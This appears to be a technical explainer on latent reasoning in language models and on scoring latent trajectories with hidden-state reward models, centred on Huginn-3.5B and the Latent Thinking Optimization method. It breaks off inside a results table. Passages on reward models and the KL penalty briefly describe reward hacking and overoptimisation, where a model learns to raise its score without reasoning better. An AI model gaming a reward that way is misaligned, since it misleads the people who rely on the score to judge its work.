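# Whether a language model's latent thoughts carry reward information and can be optimised without an external reward model

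## Latent thoughts, rewards and reward models

In latent reasoning, a language model works through a problem in internal vectors (lists of numbers) instead of written words. Most models that reason write out their steps before they answer, so a person or a second model trained to grade the steps can read them. Latent reasoning drops some or all of this writing, which can save a lot of text but leaves fewer steps to read or grade.

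For a language model that reasons in vectors, the first question is whether the vectors show if the reasoning is going well. The second is whether anyone can improve the reasoning directly, without first training a grader in the usual way. Du, Dong and Ning (2025) answer yes to the first in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, whose subtitle claims that such a model "secretly encodes reward signals in its latent thoughts". Their method for improving the reasoning still trains a small network on answers marked right or wrong. The answers to both questions therefore depend heavily on what counts as a latent thought and what "without an external reward model" excludes.

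### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It converts each token into a vector called an embedding and passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the vector at every position using the vectors at earlier positions. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state.

The output head follows the last layer and turns its hidden state into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, write this step as $\mathrm{softmax}(W h_t)$, where $h_t$ is the last layer's hidden state at position $t$ and $W$ is the head's weight matrix. Softmax rescales the values in $W h_t$ into probabilities that add up to one. The model picks a token from that distribution, appends it to the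 text and repeats the process.

In written chain of thought, a language model generates intermediate steps one token at a time before it answers. Choosing each token discards much of the information in the model's hidden state. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, 2025) describes a model with 5,280 numbers in each hidden state and a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so a single token carries at most 16 bits.

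### Four kinds of latent thought, and a fifth use of the word

A latent thought is a vector that serves as a reasoning step in place of text. A latent trajectory is the sequence of latent thoughts in one attempt at a question. Surveys cited in *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) group the methods by whether the vectors take the place of tokens in the text sequence or run through the network's layers.

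Geiping and colleagues' model, Huginn-3.5B, adds depth by running some of its layers repeatedly. Two layers, the prelude, first turn the input tokens into an embedded input $e$. A block of four layers, $R$, then starts from a state $s_0$ of random noise and computes $s_i = R(e, s_{i-1})$ on pass $i$. Each $s_i$ is a latent thought. Two final layers, the coda, turn the last state into next-token probabilities. With 32 passes, the eight layers amount to a network 132 layers deep.

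On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems, Huginn scored 34.8% with 32 passes and 0% with one, under strict marking. That gap overstates the benefit of looping, because training varied the number of passes around an average of about 32 and rarely used just one. In a fairer comparison, with an otherwise matching model without the loop, the looped model scored 9.0% and the other 1.8% after 180 billion tokens of training each. Both tests prompted the models to write out their steps, so the loop was adding to written reasoning, not replacing it. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) points out that each pass requires another full run through the block and, in standard implementations, more memory.

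Starting the loop from fresh random noise gives a new latent trajectory on the same question and sometimes a new answer. Du and colleagues use this to collect right and wrong attempts to compare. However, Geiping and colleagues start from noise partly because it pushes the loop towards the same end state whatever the noise was. Where this works perfectly, resampling the noise should not change the answer.

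Coconut, a system from Hao and colleagues at Meta, places latent thoughts in the text sequence between special markers. Between the markers, the model skips the output head and uses its last hidden state as the next input embedding. Training starts from written solutions. At stage $k$, Hao and colleagues replace the first $k$ written steps with $k \times c$ latent thoughts, where $c$ is the number of thoughts they choose per step. The training loss counts only the remaining text, so the thoughts are trained only to help predict that text.

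*The Weight of Silence* (2026) explains that latent thoughts are appealing because a thought that never commits to one word could in principle hold several candidate next steps at once. A practical drawback is that Coconut is deterministic. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling for Latent Reasoning Models* (You, Li and colleagues, 2025) notes that models of this type have no built-in way to sample a second trajectory and no probability to attach to a thought. Researchers who want variety have to add randomness themselves.

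Soft thinking also works along the text and needs no training. In *Soft Thinking* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025), the model computes its usual next-token probabilities but doesn't pick a token. Its next input is the blend $\sum_k p[k]\,e(k)$, where $p[k]$ is the probability of token $k$, $e(k)$ is its embedding, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. If the model gives 60% to "add" and 40% to "subtract", the next input is a 60/40 mix of their embeddings. When the most likely token is the one that ends the thinking, the model returns to ordinary text.

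Soft thinking's blended inputs always stay within the range of real token embeddings, and Zhang and colleagues argue that this makes the method better suited than Coconut to larger models. Coconut feeds raw hidden states back in as inputs. Above about 7 billion parameters, the input embeddings and the output head usually have separate weights, so these hidden states differ from the embeddings the model normally receives. On the reasoning model QwQ-32B, soft thinking raised average accuracy over four maths and science benchmarks from 83.8% to 86.3%. About two thirds of that rise comes from AIME 2024, a contest with only 30 problems, so the gain is less certain than the average suggests.

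The remaining kind of latent thought requires no change to the model. In *Latent Space Chain-of-Embedding Enables Output-free LLM Self-Evaluation*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) treat the ordinary passage through the layers as a thinking path. At each layer $l$ they average the hidden states of all the output tokens to get $h_l$, and the trajectory is the sequence $h_0, h_1, \dots, h_L$, where $L$ is the number of layers. Du and colleagues use the same reading to extend their method from Huginn to ordinary models such as Llama and Mistral. This is the loosest use of the term "latent thought", because nobody trained those layers to act as reasoning steps, and in Wang and colleagues' experiments the models were writing out a chain of thought anyway.

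Statisticians have yet another use for "latent": a variable is latent when nobody observes it. Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, write the probability of an answer as

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid z, x)$$

where $x$ is the question, $y$ the answer and $z$ a possible written rationale. The sum runs over every rationale the model might produce. Here $z$ is plain text that anyone could print. It counts as latent only because the training data holds questions and answers and no rationales. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) gives newer thinking traces the same treatment. A paper can therefore advertise latent reasoning and have no vectors standing in for words.

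### Reward models and verifiers

A reward is a number that measures how good an output is, and a reward model is a network that learns to predict it. The usual way to train one comes from chat assistants. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, and had them rank four to nine responses to the same prompt. Each ranking is split into pairs of a preferred and a rejected response. The contractors agreed with one another about 73% of the time, so the training data is noisy.

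The Bradley-Terry model turns such pairs into scores. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the loss for one pair as

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(y_c \mid x) - r_\theta(y_r \mid x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_c$ the chosen response, $y_r$ the rejected one, and $r_\theta(y \mid x)$ the score that a network with weights $\theta$ gives to response $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Applied to the gap between two scores, it gives the predicted probability that a person prefers the first response. A gap of 0 means a coin flip, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Only gaps matter. Add 10 to every score and the predictions stay the same, so a score of 4 tells you nothing by itself.

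A text reward model is normally a language model with a small linear layer in place of its output head. That layer turns the hidden state at the last token into one number, so the reward model scores finished text using its own hidden states. A hidden-state scorer is a small network that instead takes the hidden states of the model doing the reasoning and uses them to estimate whether the answer will be correct.

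Reasoning problems often have a right answer, so a reward model can be trained on them without preference data. An outcome reward model is trained on sampled answers labelled correct or wrong, with the loss $-[c \log p + (1-c)\log(1-p)]$, where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $p$ is the predicted probability of correctness. A process reward model scores every step instead. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) compared the two by having each model pick from 500 solutions to a problem. Step-level supervision gave better results at every amount of training data.

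That advantage does not always hold in training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) report in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* that outcome-level rewards can work better than step-level ones during training, because noisy step scores can lead to reward hacking, in which a model learns to score higher without reasoning any better.

Neither sort of text reward model can grade a latent thought because, as You et al. point out, the vectors have no linguistic form. Du et al. instead use an outcome label, calling a latent trajectory correct if it leads to a correct answer. Under this label, a lucky guess counts as good reasoning.

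A verifier is a fixed rule or program, with no learned parts, that compares the final number with a known answer or runs the code against tests. Liu and colleagues mention that reward models are often called "verifier models", which is unfortunate because whether the judge was learned makes a big difference to how easily a model can fool it. According to *VeriGate* (2026), a trustworthy verifier is hard to hack but gives only one score at the end, which doesn't show which steps helped, while a process reward model gives more detail but can be biased and open to hacking. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) tries to combine the advantages of both by having programs check the individual steps, but these checks rely on steps with declared types, which latent thoughts don't have.

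### Putting a score to work

The simplest use of a score is best-of-N, which means sampling N attempts and keeping the one that scores highest. Its success depends on how well the scorer ranks attempts. Researchers usually measure this by AUC, the chance that a random correct attempt gets a higher score than a random incorrect one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect scorer gets 1.0. AUC can overstate how useful a scorer is for best-of-N if researchers pool attempts at many different questions, because a scorer that only spots easy questions will do well, whereas best-of-N requires it to separate attempts at the same question. Liu and colleagues similarly warn that a reward model's accuracy may not match its performance in best-of-N.

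A score can also shift the model's behaviour as a whole, which is the business of reinforcement learning. Du and colleagues write the goal as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{z \sim \pi(z \mid x)}\big[r(x,z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(z \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(z \mid x)\big)$$

where $\pi(z \mid x)$ is the probability of producing reasoning $z$ on question $x$, and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the same probability under the original model. $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over reasoning sampled from $\pi$, and $r(x,z)$ is the reward. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the same samples, and the positive number $\beta$ sets its price. The whole second term is the KL penalty. Making a piece of reasoning ten times likelier than it used to be costs about $2.3\beta$ each time the model produces it.

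The penalty is needed because a learned reward is only an estimate. Optimising it too strongly leads to overoptimisation, where the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls. InstructGPT's training included a KL penalty for this reason. In Du and colleagues' version, which works on a fixed set of samples, the method becomes best-of-N as $\beta$ approaches zero. Larger values have an exact solution that favours high-scoring attempts without always choosing the top one. All of this assumes that $z$ has a probability, so it does not apply to Coconut, whose latent thoughts are deterministic, unless noise is added.

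To change a model's weights, the basic method is the policy gradient, known in its simplest form as REINFORCE. The model samples an output $y$, something scores it, and the update is

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\, R(x,y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ now stands for the weights of the model in training, $\alpha$ is a small step size, $R(x,y)$ is the reward, and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of $y$ under the current weights. The gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction that makes $y$ likelier. A positive reward moves the weights that way and a negative one moves them back. Lambert derives the rule from the identity $\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p$, which turns the gradient of an average into an average that sampling can estimate.

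The rule doesn't require differentiating $R$, so the reward can come from a black box such as a verifier. However, its updates are noisy because every part of an output is credited or blamed using the same reward. Practical versions compare each attempt's reward with a baseline. GRPO, which is popular for reasoning, bases this comparison on the other attempts at the same question.

### What "without an external reward model" can mean

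The phrase has at least three readings: no separate scoring network, no labels, or no verifier. Methods that satisfy one often fail another.

| Where the score comes from | Separate scoring network? | Labels? | Verifier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text reward model trained on preferences | Yes | No, human rankings | No |
| LRM (latent reward model), the hidden-state scorer of Du and colleagues | Yes, a small one | Yes | Only to produce the labels |
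| Checked answers used directly as the reward | No | Yes | Yes |
| Layer-path score of Wang and colleagues | No | No | No |

The conventional preference model needs only one of the three. A self-derived reward, which comes from the model's own probabilities or judgement, can do without all of them. On paper, so can Wang and colleagues' score, which adds up how far the averaged hidden state moves from layer to layer and subtracts how much it turns. But they chose to add the first and subtract the second after comparing correct and incorrect answers from one model on four datasets, so designing the score required labels even though computing it does not.

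Methods also differ in what they optimise. Choosing among samples, as in best-of-N, doesn't change the model and cannot find an answer that none of the samples contained. Adjusting the latent vectors during a single question can go beyond the samples. The REINFORCE rule works there too, with the vectors in place of $\theta$, but the adjustments are lost once the question is over. Training the weights changes every later answer. An inaccurate score can therefore do more damage in training, where it can teach the model to produce more poor answers, than in best-of-N, where it can only pick a poor answer that the model would have produced anyway.

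## Huginn-3.5B: telling correct from incorrect reasoning in hidden states

A score read from hidden states is only worth optimising if it tracks whether answers are correct. Evidence that such a score can do this came several years before Huginn, from ordinary language models not designed to reason in vectors.

### Probes on ordinary models

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's hidden states, usually without changing the model. If the probe predicts some property of the text better than chance, the hidden states must hold information about that property. A hidden-state scorer is a probe that predicts correctness.

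*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) describes an earlier, related method that adds an extra output, called a value head, to a language model and trains this output to predict whether the model knows the answer to a question. The researchers also tried training models to state their confidence as a percentage, but they kept the value head because early experiments showed no major gains from the change.

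*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) presents a method that needs no labels. It turns each yes-or-no question into two statements, one with the answer "Yes" and one with "No", and looks for a direction in the hidden states that puts the two on opposite sides. A direction that tracks truth would do this, and few other features are likely to. But the condition is met equally well if the sides are swapped, so the method can separate true statements from false ones without identifying which group is true.

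Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, used labelled statements to train a small network to classify statements as true or false from a model's hidden states. They tested it on a topic left out of training, so that it couldn't succeed only by learning facts about a subject. It classified between 60% and 80% of statements correctly, depending on which topic they left out. When prompted to judge the statements itself, the model got no more than 56% right.

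A probe's performance depends heavily on which token it reads. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker et al., 2024) compared positions in free-form answers, including the "exact answer tokens", which would make a right answer wrong if changed. In a sentence about the capital of Connecticut, that means "Hartford". On maths questions for Mistral-7B-Instruct, a probe had an AUC of 0.72 at the end of the question, 0.74 at the last generated token and 0.92 at the exact answer. The probe could therefore predict correctness to some extent before the model wrote anything, but it did much better when it read the answer itself. Probes also transferred poorly between tasks that call for different skills, which counts against a single universal signal for truth.

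### Models that write long chains of thought

Reasoning models often reach several provisional answers before the final one. In *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025) split each chain of thought where the model changed course, at words like "wait" or "alternatively", and had another language model mark each provisional answer right or wrong. They then trained a probe to predict these marks from the last layer's hidden state at the end of each piece. For R1-Distill-Llama-8B, an open reasoning model, the probe's AUC was 0.82 on GSM8K and 0.84 on MATH, a harder set of problems, but only 0.67 on logic puzzles. A probe trained on GSM8K scored 0.56 on the logic puzzles, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

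The probe was also tested on hidden states from before the provisional answer appeared. Its accuracy on MATH peaked at 79%. It was 14 points below that peak when 10% of the way through a piece of reasoning, and 5 points below at 95%. *Knowing Before Saying* (2025) likewise reports that, before a chain of thought is complete, hidden states carry information about whether it will succeed.

The probes' probabilities can also be reasonably accurate. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports Brier scores of 0.157 for a probe on Qwen3-1.7B and 0.121 for one on Qwen3-14B. The Brier score is the average squared error of a probability forecast, so always forecasting 50% would score 0.25.

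### A hundred attempts at each problem

Du and colleagues (ICLR 2026) looked for the same kind of signal in Huginn's latent thoughts. They began with SVAMP, a set of grade-school maths problems, and MBPP, a set of basic Python programming tasks. They ran Huginn 100 times on each problem from different random starting states and picked out the problems it had answered both correctly and incorrectly. Then they projected the latent trajectories from 5,280 dimensions to three and plotted them.

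In the plots, correct attempts at a problem cluster together and converge on similar end points, while incorrect attempts are more scattered. Both kinds move sharply in the first few passes through the loop, more smoothly in the middle, and hardly at all by the end. Attempts at maths problems settle sooner than attempts at programming problems. Du and colleagues suggest that the early movement might reflect searching or backtracking, but the plots are weak evidence for this because a loop that starts from random noise will probably make large early moves whatever it is computing.

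The latent thoughts of correct attempts may also cluster simply because the attempts produce similar text. A maths problem has one right answer and many wrong ones, and each latent thought in this study includes a state for every output token. Geiping and colleagues found that Huginn's states follow similar paths whatever noise they start from, so two attempts that produce the same text should have similar states. This explanation works less well for programming, where many different programs can pass the same tests.

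Problems that Huginn sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong are also fairly rare. In a later test with 20 attempts at each of SVAMP's 1,000 test problems, it got 486 right every time and 454 wrong every time, leaving only 60 with both correct and incorrect attempts to compare.

### Four measures of shape

Du and colleagues then computed four statistics for every latent thought. The thought on pass $t$ is a matrix $h_t$ with $L$ rows, one for each output token, and 5,280 columns. Three of the statistics depend only on the matrix's singular values $\sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$, which measure how strongly the rows extend in different directions. Writing $p_i = \sigma_i^2 / \sum_j \sigma_j^2$ and $q_i = \sigma_i / \sum_j \sigma_j$, they are

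$$\text{entropy} = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i q_i \log q_i\Big), \qquad \text{anisotropy} = p_1.$$

The fourth, intrinsic dimension, treats the rows as $L$ points and estimates how many coordinates are needed to describe their local arrangement. It does this by comparing each point's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours.

| Measure | What it captures | Correct attempts compared with incorrect ones |
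|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly the thought spreads over its directions | Higher |
| Effective rank | Roughly how many directions it uses | Lower |
| Anisotropy | The share taken by the strongest direction | Higher |
| Intrinsic dimension | The complexity of the points' local arrangement | Higher |

The differences are small in the early passes and grow later. Du and colleagues interpret the higher entropy as richer information and the lower effective rank as less noise.

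That interpretation is shaky, because entropy and effective rank measure nearly the same thing. Both rise as the singular values become more even. The main difference is that entropy squares the values first, which reduces the weight of the small ones. The two can still move in opposite directions. For example, a matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has an entropy of 0.69 and an effective rank of 2, while one with values 1, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25 has a lower entropy, 0.61, but a higher effective rank, 3.2. So the result is possible, but it reflects the balance between large and small singular values, and it's a stretch to call one end of that balance information and the other noise. The higher anisotropy makes the interpretation even harder to support, since a more dominant top direction usually means lower entropy.

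The length of the answer could also matter. Effective rank can't exceed the number of output tokens, and estimates of intrinsic dimension are rough when there are only a few points. Du and colleagues pooled attempts at all the problems in each dataset, so some of the differences may come from correct answers being shorter or longer, or from the kinds of problem Huginn tends to solve. The statistics do show that correct and incorrect attempts have different shapes on average, but the reason is much less clear.

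### The classifier

The latent reward model (LRM) that Du and colleagues trained doesn't need anyone to choose the right statistic in advance. It first averages each latent thought over the output tokens,

$$\bar h_t = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=1}^{L} h_t^{\,i},$$

where $h_t^{\,i}$ is the state for token $i$ on pass $t$. This turns an attempt into a sequence of 32 vectors, one for each pass. A two-layer Transformer, the same type of network that language models use, processes the sequence with markers for the order of the passes. The LRM then averages the Transformer's outputs over the passes and feeds the result to a two-layer network, which produces the probability that the answer is correct.

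Du and colleagues sampled five attempts at each training problem and labelled each attempt by its final answer. That makes about 37,000 labelled attempts for GSM8K, which has 7,473 training problems, and 177,000 for their version of SVAMP, which has 35,381. MBPP has fewer than 400 training problems, so they sampled 50 attempts at each. They trained with binary cross-entropy, the same loss that outcome reward models use.

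On GSM8K, the LRM took under an hour to train on a single GPU, and it scores an attempt in about 0.08 seconds, while Huginn needs about 40 seconds to produce one. But the LRM is large for a probe. Its two Transformer layers have the same width as Huginn's, which means roughly 600 million weights if they follow the standard design. Zhang and colleagues often needed only a linear probe, which takes a single weighted sum of the hidden state. When a linear probe succeeds, the information must be readable from the hidden state with little further processing. A network with hundreds of millions of weights could be doing a lot of computation to extract it.

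The LRM's AUC on test problems varied widely between datasets. CommonsenseQA is a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

| Model and output tokens read | GSM8K | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huginn, first 10 | 0.742 | 0.980 | 0.595 | 0.742 |
| Huginn, last 10 | 0.863 | 0.987 | 0.644 | 0.773 |
| Huginn, all | 0.884 | 0.987 | 0.671 | 0.807 |
| OLMo-7B, all | 0.851 | 0.899 | 0.708 | 0.882 |
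| Llama-2-7B, all | 0.858 | 0.970 | 0.738 | 0.822 |
| Llama-2-13B, all | 0.868 | 0.974 | 0.773 | 0.839 |
| Mistral-7B, all | 0.868 | 0.992 | 0.765 | 0.794 |

For Huginn, the results are strong on maths, decent on code and weak on CommonsenseQA. The SVAMP figure is high enough to deserve some suspicion. SVAMP's problems are systematic variations on a smaller set of originals, so the training data may well include problems very similar to those in the test set.

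OLMo, Llama-2 and Mistral have no loop, so Du and colleagues used layers in place of passes and trained a separate LRM for each model. These models also have no random starting state, so the researchers changed the worked example in the prompt to get different attempts. The AUCs are close to Huginn's on GSM8K and higher on CommonsenseQA, so what the LRM detects doesn't depend on a model having been built for latent reasoning. Kirin (2026) reaches the same conclusion in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* after training similar probes on looped models and a standard one.

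Du and colleagues also report accuracy, which can be misleading when most attempts are wrong. The classifier for OLMo on GSM8K is 89.6% accurate, but OLMo solves only 12.4% of those problems, so a classifier that marked every attempt wrong would be about 87.6% accurate. The AUC of 0.851 is better evidence that the classifier can tell correct attempts from incorrect ones.

### Early in the loop, late in the text

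To see how quickly the signal appears, Du and colleagues trained 32 classifiers for each of SVAMP and MBPP. The first used only pass 1, the second used passes 1 and 2, and so on up to all 32. AUC rose with the number of passes, then levelled off close to 1.0 on SVAMP and around 0.8 on MBPP. Kirin found a similar rise in Huginn on a different task, picking the best of several finished answers. A probe on the first pass picked the best answer 33% of the time and a probe on the eighth 44%, compared with 28% by chance.

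Huginn runs its loop for every token, so pass 1 comes early in the computation of each token, but the average over output tokens includes the tokens at the end of the answer. By the time Huginn computes pass 1 for its last token, the rest of the answer is already in its input. A classifier that reads only the first few passes is therefore still reading a more or less complete answer, and its results don't show that it can tell early in the reasoning whether the answer will be right.

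The table's comparison of first and last tokens is a better test of timing. On GSM8K, where outputs are long, the first ten tokens give an AUC of 0.742 and the last ten give 0.863. Much of the signal appears late, when the model is likely to be stating its answer or to have just stated it. This fits what Orgad and colleagues found in ordinary models. The 0.742 suggests that there is some signal near the start, although part of it may just reflect how hard the question is. In *Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026), the average AUC of probes on four ordinary models fell from 0.68 to 0.55 on GSM8K when the comparison was restricted to attempts at the same question.

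Reading all the tokens works slightly better than reading only the last ten, so the signal doesn't come only from the final answer. On SVAMP, reading the first ten tokens, the last ten or all of them works almost equally well, but this probably means little. Huginn takes about 6 seconds per attempt on SVAMP and 40 on GSM8K, so its SVAMP outputs are presumably much shorter, and the first ten tokens may already include the answer.

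Kirin ran a cleaner test, using synthetic logic questions, on Ouro-RLTT, a looped model that passes each token through its 48 layers four times. In an earlier version, the probe read everything up to the line marked as the final answer. An audit showed that in 56% of the answers the model had already stated the correct conclusion by that point, so the probe could have been checking an answer instead of predicting one. The new test used only the first 48 tokens and excluded any attempt that had already stated an answer. The probe still had an AUC of 0.758, compared with 0.515 for the probabilities the model gave to its own tokens.

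So a looped model's hidden states can hold information about correctness before the answer appears, at least on this task. Kirin's tests on GSM8K were inconclusive. But a separate language model that Kirin fine-tuned to read the same 48 tokens as plain text reached 0.770, so on these questions correctness was about as easy to predict from the text as from the hidden states.

Huginn also writes out text, and the LRM reads the states that go with that text. This is a problem for the claim that latent thoughts "secretly" encode a reward. The natural control would be a classifier of similar size, trained on the same labels, that sees only the written output. Du and colleagues did not include one, so we can't tell how much of the 0.884 on GSM8K comes from information that isn't in the text.

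### Predicting outcomes and judging thoughts

The LRM learns from final answers, so it predicts outcomes rather than the quality of the thoughts themselves. An attempt that goes well until a slip in the last line gets the same label as one that makes no sense from the start. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) notes that, for probes on written reasoning, labels based on the final answer don't record how an attempt failed or at which step.

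That paper also tries a more informative label. The researchers stop an attempt partway, let the model continue from there many times, and record how often it reaches a correct answer. If the rate drops sharply after a step, that step probably caused the error. The LRM isn't trained on labels like these. It gives one probability for a whole attempt, and even the classifiers that read only a few passes were trained on whether the final answer was correct. A low score could help reject an attempt, but it wouldn't show which latent thought to fix.

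Because the LRM needs labels, it also cannot be trained from scratch in a domain where nobody can check answers. GSM-Symbolic, a harder variant of GSM8K, has no training problems, so Du and colleagues had to use the classifier they trained on GSM8K. Accuracy barely changed when they picked among Huginn's answers using label-free scores, which Wang and colleagues compute from the path of the hidden states.

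## Latent Thinking Optimization: choosing among latent trajectories

Latent Thinking Optimization (LTO), developed by Du and colleagues, uses the LRM to choose among a model's attempts at a question. It runs the model several times, scores the latent trajectory of each attempt, and picks one at random, with higher-scoring attempts more likely to be picked. LTO only selects among attempts that have already produced answers. It doesn't edit latent thoughts or change the model's weights.

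### Reweighting the samples

LTO starts from the goal of a high average reward minus a KL penalty. With a fixed set of $N$ attempts, the only unknowns are $N$ probabilities. Let $p_i$ be the probability of choosing attempt $i$, $r_i$ its score from the LRM, and $q_i$ its probability under the original model. The task is to maximise

$$\sum_i p_i r_i - \beta \sum_i p_i \log \frac{p_i}{q_i}$$

while keeping the $p_i$ adding up to one. The standard way to impose a condition like this is to add a term $\lambda(\sum_i p_i - 1)$, where $\lambda$ is a constant to solve for. Setting the derivative with respect to each $p_i$ to zero gives

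$$r_i - \beta\left(\log \frac{p_i}{q_i} + 1\right) + \lambda = 0.$$

Rearranged, this means that $p_i$ equals $q_i e^{r_i/\beta}$ times a factor that is the same for every attempt. Dividing by the total removes that factor:

$$p_i = \frac{q_i\, e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\, e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Each attempt's new weight is its original weight multiplied by $\exp(r_i/\beta)$. *ExpBoN* (2026) credits this result to work by Csiszár in 1975.

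The $q_i$ look like a problem, because it's hard to estimate how likely Huginn was to produce a particular latent trajectory. But they aren't needed. The attempts came from the original model, so the trajectories it favours already turn up more often among the $N$. Giving every attempt equal weight takes care of this, and multiplying by $q_i$ as well would count it twice. With equal weights the formula becomes

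$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\beta}}.$$

Du and colleagues keep $q_i$ in their formula, but their algorithm picks among the attempts with equal weights, so it follows the simpler version without $q_i$. Their proof that the algorithm matches their formula holds only if all the $q_i$ are equal. This is a small mistake in the write-up and doesn't make the method worse.

### The algorithm, line by line

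The algorithm takes a question, the model, the LRM, a value for $\beta$, the number of attempts to sample ($N$) and the number to keep ($M$). It then runs as follows:

1. Start with an empty set of kept attempts, and set the highest score so far, $r_{\max}$, to zero.
2. Run the model $N$ times on the question. Score each attempt with the LRM and raise $r_{\max}$ whenever a score beats it.
3. Pick one of the $N$ attempts, each with equal probability, and draw a random number $u$ between 0 and 1.
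4. Compute the acceptance probability $\phi_i = \exp((r_i - r_{\max})/\beta)$ for that attempt.
5. If $u$ is at least $\phi_i$, reject the attempt and go back to step 3. Otherwise keep it.
6. Stop when the set holds $M$ attempts. In the experiments $M$ is 1.

The top-scoring attempt has $\phi_i = 1$, so the algorithm always keeps it when it is picked, and it keeps lower-scoring attempts less often. On each pass through steps 3 to 5, the chance of picking and keeping attempt $i$ is $\phi_i/N$, so the chance that attempt $i$ is finally kept is $\phi_i / \sum_j \phi_j$. The factor $\exp(-r_{\max}/\beta)$ cancels from the numerator and denominator, leaving the formula above.

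Suppose the LRM gives three attempts scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2.

| Score | Acceptance probability, $\beta = 0.1$ | Chance of selection, $\beta = 0.1$ | Acceptance probability, $\beta = 1$ | Chance of selection, $\beta = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 0.95 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 0.6 | 0.050 | 0.05 | 0.74 | 0.33 |
| 0.2 | 0.0009 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.22 |

At $\beta = 1$ the scores affect the choice only slightly, while at $\beta = 0.1$ the top attempt is nearly always chosen. At $\beta = 0.01$ the second attempt's acceptance probability falls to $e^{-30}$, or about one in ten trillion. As $\beta$ approaches zero, the acceptance probability of every attempt below the top score goes to zero, and the method reduces to best-of-N.

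The rejection loop isn't really necessary when keeping a single attempt. All the scores are available by the end of step 2, so one could compute the $p_i$ directly and draw once. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) describes exactly that procedure for written responses. *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used the same acceptance rule to choose written responses for training a model on preferences. LTO adds to this earlier work by scoring latent trajectories instead of text.

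### Does the penalty help?

Du and colleagues argue that LTO needs $\beta$ because the LRM makes mistakes, which best-of-N would exploit. In the 2023 rejection-sampling paper, $\beta$ likewise represents how far to trust the reward model. Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025), in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens*, support the idea with theory and experiments, finding that softening best-of-N in this way reduces overoptimisation, especially when the reward model is poor.

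It is much less clear that the penalty matters in LTO's own results. Du and colleagues tried values of $\beta$ from 0.001 to 0.1, and LTO beat the unassisted model at all of them. But at $\beta = 0.001$, an attempt that scores 0.01 higher than another is about 22,000 times more likely to be selected, so LTO is nearly the same as best-of-N at the bottom of that range. Their main comparison doesn't list best-of-N with the LRM separately, and beating the unassisted model at every setting doesn't show that a larger $\beta$ is better than a smaller one. With only 20 attempts to choose from, best-of-N may not optimise the score strongly enough for the penalty to make much difference.

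Small values of $\beta$ also make the samples follow the ideal distribution over all possible trajectories less closely. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* gives an upper limit on the KL divergence between the two, for rewards between 0 and 1. With 20 samples, the limit is about 0.014 at $\beta = 1$, which guarantees a very close match. At $\beta = 0.1$ it is about 275, which is too large to be useful. The limit grows because the ideal distribution concentrates on the best trajectories as $\beta$ shrinks, and 20 samples may not include any of them.

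### Results on Huginn

In the main experiments, LTO and its rivals each chose one of 20 attempts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Method | GSM8K | GSM-Symbolic | SVAMP | CommonsenseQA | MBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt, no selection | 32.6 | 26.5 | 51.7 | 50.0 | 27.8 |
| Majority vote | 33.3 | 26.9 | 51.1 | 50.4 | 28.8 |
| Highest confidence score | 34.2 | 28.1 | 52.4 | 50.7 | 28.8 |
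| Model's verbal judgement of its answers | 26.2 | 19.3 | 51.8 | 50.5 | 22.6 |
| Chain-of-Embedding score, CoE-R | 33.0 | 25.9 | 51.0 | 50.4 | 27.6 |
| Chain-of-Embedding score, CoE-C | 32.4 | 25.6 | 51.6 | 50.7 | 28.0 |
| Majority vote weighted by the LRM | 37.5 | 30.1 | 53.7 | 50.9 | 29.5 |
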